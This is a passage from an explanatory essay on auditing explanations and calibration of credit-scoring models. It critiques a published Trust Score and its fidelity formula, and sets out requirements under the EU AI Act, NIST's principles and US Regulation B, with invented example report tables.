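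An explanation with a robustness of 1.0 and a fidelity of 0.5 averages 0.75, and so does one with 0.7 and 0.8. The first is perfectly stable but may misdescribe the model, while the second is less stable but more faithful. If the auditor instead required at least 0.7 on each score, the first would fail and the second would pass. Someone would have to justify the 0.7 cutoff, and an explanation with 0.69 is hardly worse than one with 0.70, but minimums stop a high score on one property from making up for a low score on the other.

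The weights can make this worse. Ralinirina and colleagues suggest giving robustness more weight when the audience is not technical, but people without technical training are probably the least able to notice that a stable explanation is wrong. If robustness had a weight of 0.8, an explanation with perfect robustness and no fidelity would score 0.8.

#### The framework's own results

The researchers tested the score on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar, with three types of model and a regularized version of each, which they had constrained to fit the training data less closely. The Trust Scores ranged from 0.640 to 0.871, and regularization raised all six pairs of model and explainer. These two results, both for SHAP, show what the sum hides:

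| Model | Robustness | Fidelity | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| Regularized neural network | 0.748 | 0.866 | 0.807 |

The totals are almost equal, but with a minimum of 0.7 on each score, only the neural network would pass.

There is a more serious problem with the fidelity score. Its formula is

F = 1 − | f(x) − f(x with the top features masked) | / | f(x) |

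apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Masking means replacing a feature with its average. The paper reads a value near 1 as evidence that the top features matter, but the formula gives 1 when masking them changes nothing.

Dana's application shows the error. Replacing her debt ratio with the typical value lowers her risk from 40% to 20%, so an explanation that ranks debt first gets a fidelity of 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. Replacing her years employed changes nothing, so an explanation that ranks years employed first gets a perfect 1. If every applicant received that same explanation, its robustness would also be 1, and Dana's letter would get a Trust Score of 1.0 even though it names an input that played no part in her refusal.

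The published figures fit the fidelity formula better than they fit the paper's interpretation of it. For the original neural network, masking the three features that LIME ranked highest gave a fidelity of 0.984, and masking 82 of the 83 features gave 0.734. By the formula, the output changed by about 2% and 27% respectively, as one would expect if three features matter less than 82. The paper instead takes the 0.984 as proof that the three features are important.

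The paper calls XGBoost's fidelity uninformative because it stayed at 0.620 no matter how many features the researchers masked. But the first three features may have accounted for the whole change.

There is another reason to doubt XGBoost's high robustness score. For some inputs where the model was nearly certain, SHAP gave every feature an attribution of zero. To compute the score, the researchers added a tiny number to each attribution, which turned each of these explanations into equal shares for all 83 features. These explanations are identical, so comparing any two of them gives perfect robustness, as with the constant explainer.

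Separate minimums would not have corrected the fidelity formula, but a reader who sees the two scores separately can at least ask what each measures. The paper's broader warning still holds, because models with an AUC above 0.99 produced empty explanations.

#### Scores from vendors, and a scoresheet instead

In *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions Through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023) come close to inferring interpretability from consistency. Their importance stability score measures how little each feature's share of the explanation varies across the whole dataset, and they describe a perfect score as "the most easily explainable model". Several of them work for Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software.

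Suppose half of the applicants have Dana's attributions and half have Lena's. The correct explanations score 0.44 by the paper's formula. Giving every applicant Dana's explanation would score 1, even though it would be wrong for half of them.

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) uses separate entries instead of a total score. They cover whether explanations reflect the system's actual reasoning, what steps ensure this, whether explanations indicate confidence, and whether the system can answer questions such as how to change the inputs to get a different outcome. A lender whose software offered only attributions would have to leave the entry for such questions blank, and Dana would learn more about the system from that blank than from a score of 0.8.

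### What the law and standards require

None of the provisions below mentions a consistency or calibration score, so Dana's lender can't assume that a good score would satisfy a regulator. A score could still help meet some of the provisions.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues observe in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) that these duties are detailed but come with limited guidance on how to meet them.

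Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups and give information that helps explain its output. A consistency score could support that explanatory information, and a calibration score would be a sensible accuracy metric, but neither would show that a loan officer can interpret the output.

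**Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in those respects throughout the system's life. "Consistent" refers to performance, so a stability score for explanations would be weak evidence of compliance. Calibration is more relevant, especially if the lender keeps measuring it.

**Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation when a decision affects them significantly and, in their view, adversely. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Article 86, EU AI Act* adds that the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A stability test could show that the main reason in Dana's letter depends on a trivial detail, but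 passing the test would not make the letter meaningful.

These articles apply from different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. Under the amended *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, Articles 13 and 15 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers credit. Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products.

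Article 86 is in a different chapter, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, and it appears to have applied since the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. Whether it has force before December 2027 is debatable, because the amendment also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

#### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the voluntary *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021). Two of the principles are that a system should give reasons for its outputs and that its users should be able to understand those reasons. The other two are relevant to the checks.

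Explanation accuracy means that an explanation correctly reflects why the system produced its output. This is close to faithfulness, so requiring it amounts to requiring premise 2 of the inference. A good consistency score cannot establish explanation accuracy, though a poor one can be a reason to investigate it.

Knowledge limits means that a system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output. Calibration matters for the confidence requirement but does not test whether the system stays within its intended conditions. To check that, a tester would have to include applications outside those conditions, such as one with the income in the wrong currency.

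#### Refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Its official commentary describes two acceptable ways to find those reasons in a scoring system. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed.

The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a scorecard awards more points for lower risk:

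| | Dana | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 33 | 32 |
| Debt ratio | 25 | 42 | 35 |

Compared with all applicants, Dana is 13 points short on income and 17 on debt ratio, so debt is the main reason for her denial. Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, she is 12 points short on income and 10 on debt ratio, so income is the main reason. Both calculations are repeatable and change smoothly with her inputs. A consistency score could detect reasons that change at random, but it could not show which comparison the lender should use.

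Calibration has little bearing on whether the stated reasons are accurate. It is more relevant to another part of Regulation B, which requires a lender that scores applicants' age to use a statistically sound system and revalidate it periodically.

### What a report of the checks should disclose

A score is usable only if the reader can tell what the tester did. The lender might report its results like this, with invented figures:

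| Item | Stability check |
|---|---|
| Model and explainer | Model 3.2, SHAP with the typical applicant as baseline, 16 runs averaged |
| Date and cases | 1 October 2026, 1,000 recent applications |
| Perturbations | 50 copies of each, with every input changed by up to 0.1 on a common scale |
| Predictions preserved | 96% of copies kept the same decision and a risk within one point, and the rest were excluded |
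| Result | The main reason stayed the same in 91% of the remaining pairs |
| Constant explanation, same test | 100% |
| Comparison with random features | Replacing the top feature lowered risk by 12 points, a random one by 5 |

The 91% figure looks close to perfect without the sixth row. Only the last row is evidence that the attributions describe the model. The share of predictions preserved matters because a strict filter can leave only the easiest cases.

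| Item | Calibration check |
|---|---|
| Model and cases | Model 3.2, 4,000 loans approved in early 2025, with outcomes to June 2026 |
| People left out | Refused applicants, whose outcomes nobody knows |
| Calibration error | 1.9 points with ten equal bins; about 1.2 expected from chance |
| Resolution | 0.005 out of a possible 0.109 |
| Salaried applicants | Calibration error of 1.5 points, from 3,700 loans |
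| Self-employed applicants | Calibration error of 9.0 points, from 300 loans |

The overall error is only 1.9 points, but the error for self-employed people, in the last row, is 9.0. Chance alone would produce an error of about 4.5 points in a group that small, so the larger figure is a reason to collect more data before relying on the estimates for this group. A loan officer can also see from the low resolution that the model separates good and bad risks only modestly among the people it approves. The lender should add the availability rate for each group of recipients, because applicants may never see these estimates.

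A report should also state when the tester chose the settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, show that ordinary, defensible choices in an evaluation can change which explainer scores best, so someone could make those choices to favour a result. They propose ranking explainers across many settings instead of one. A lender can also fix its settings before it sees any scores and keep them the same across audits. If it has to change them, it can publish the results under both the old and new settings.
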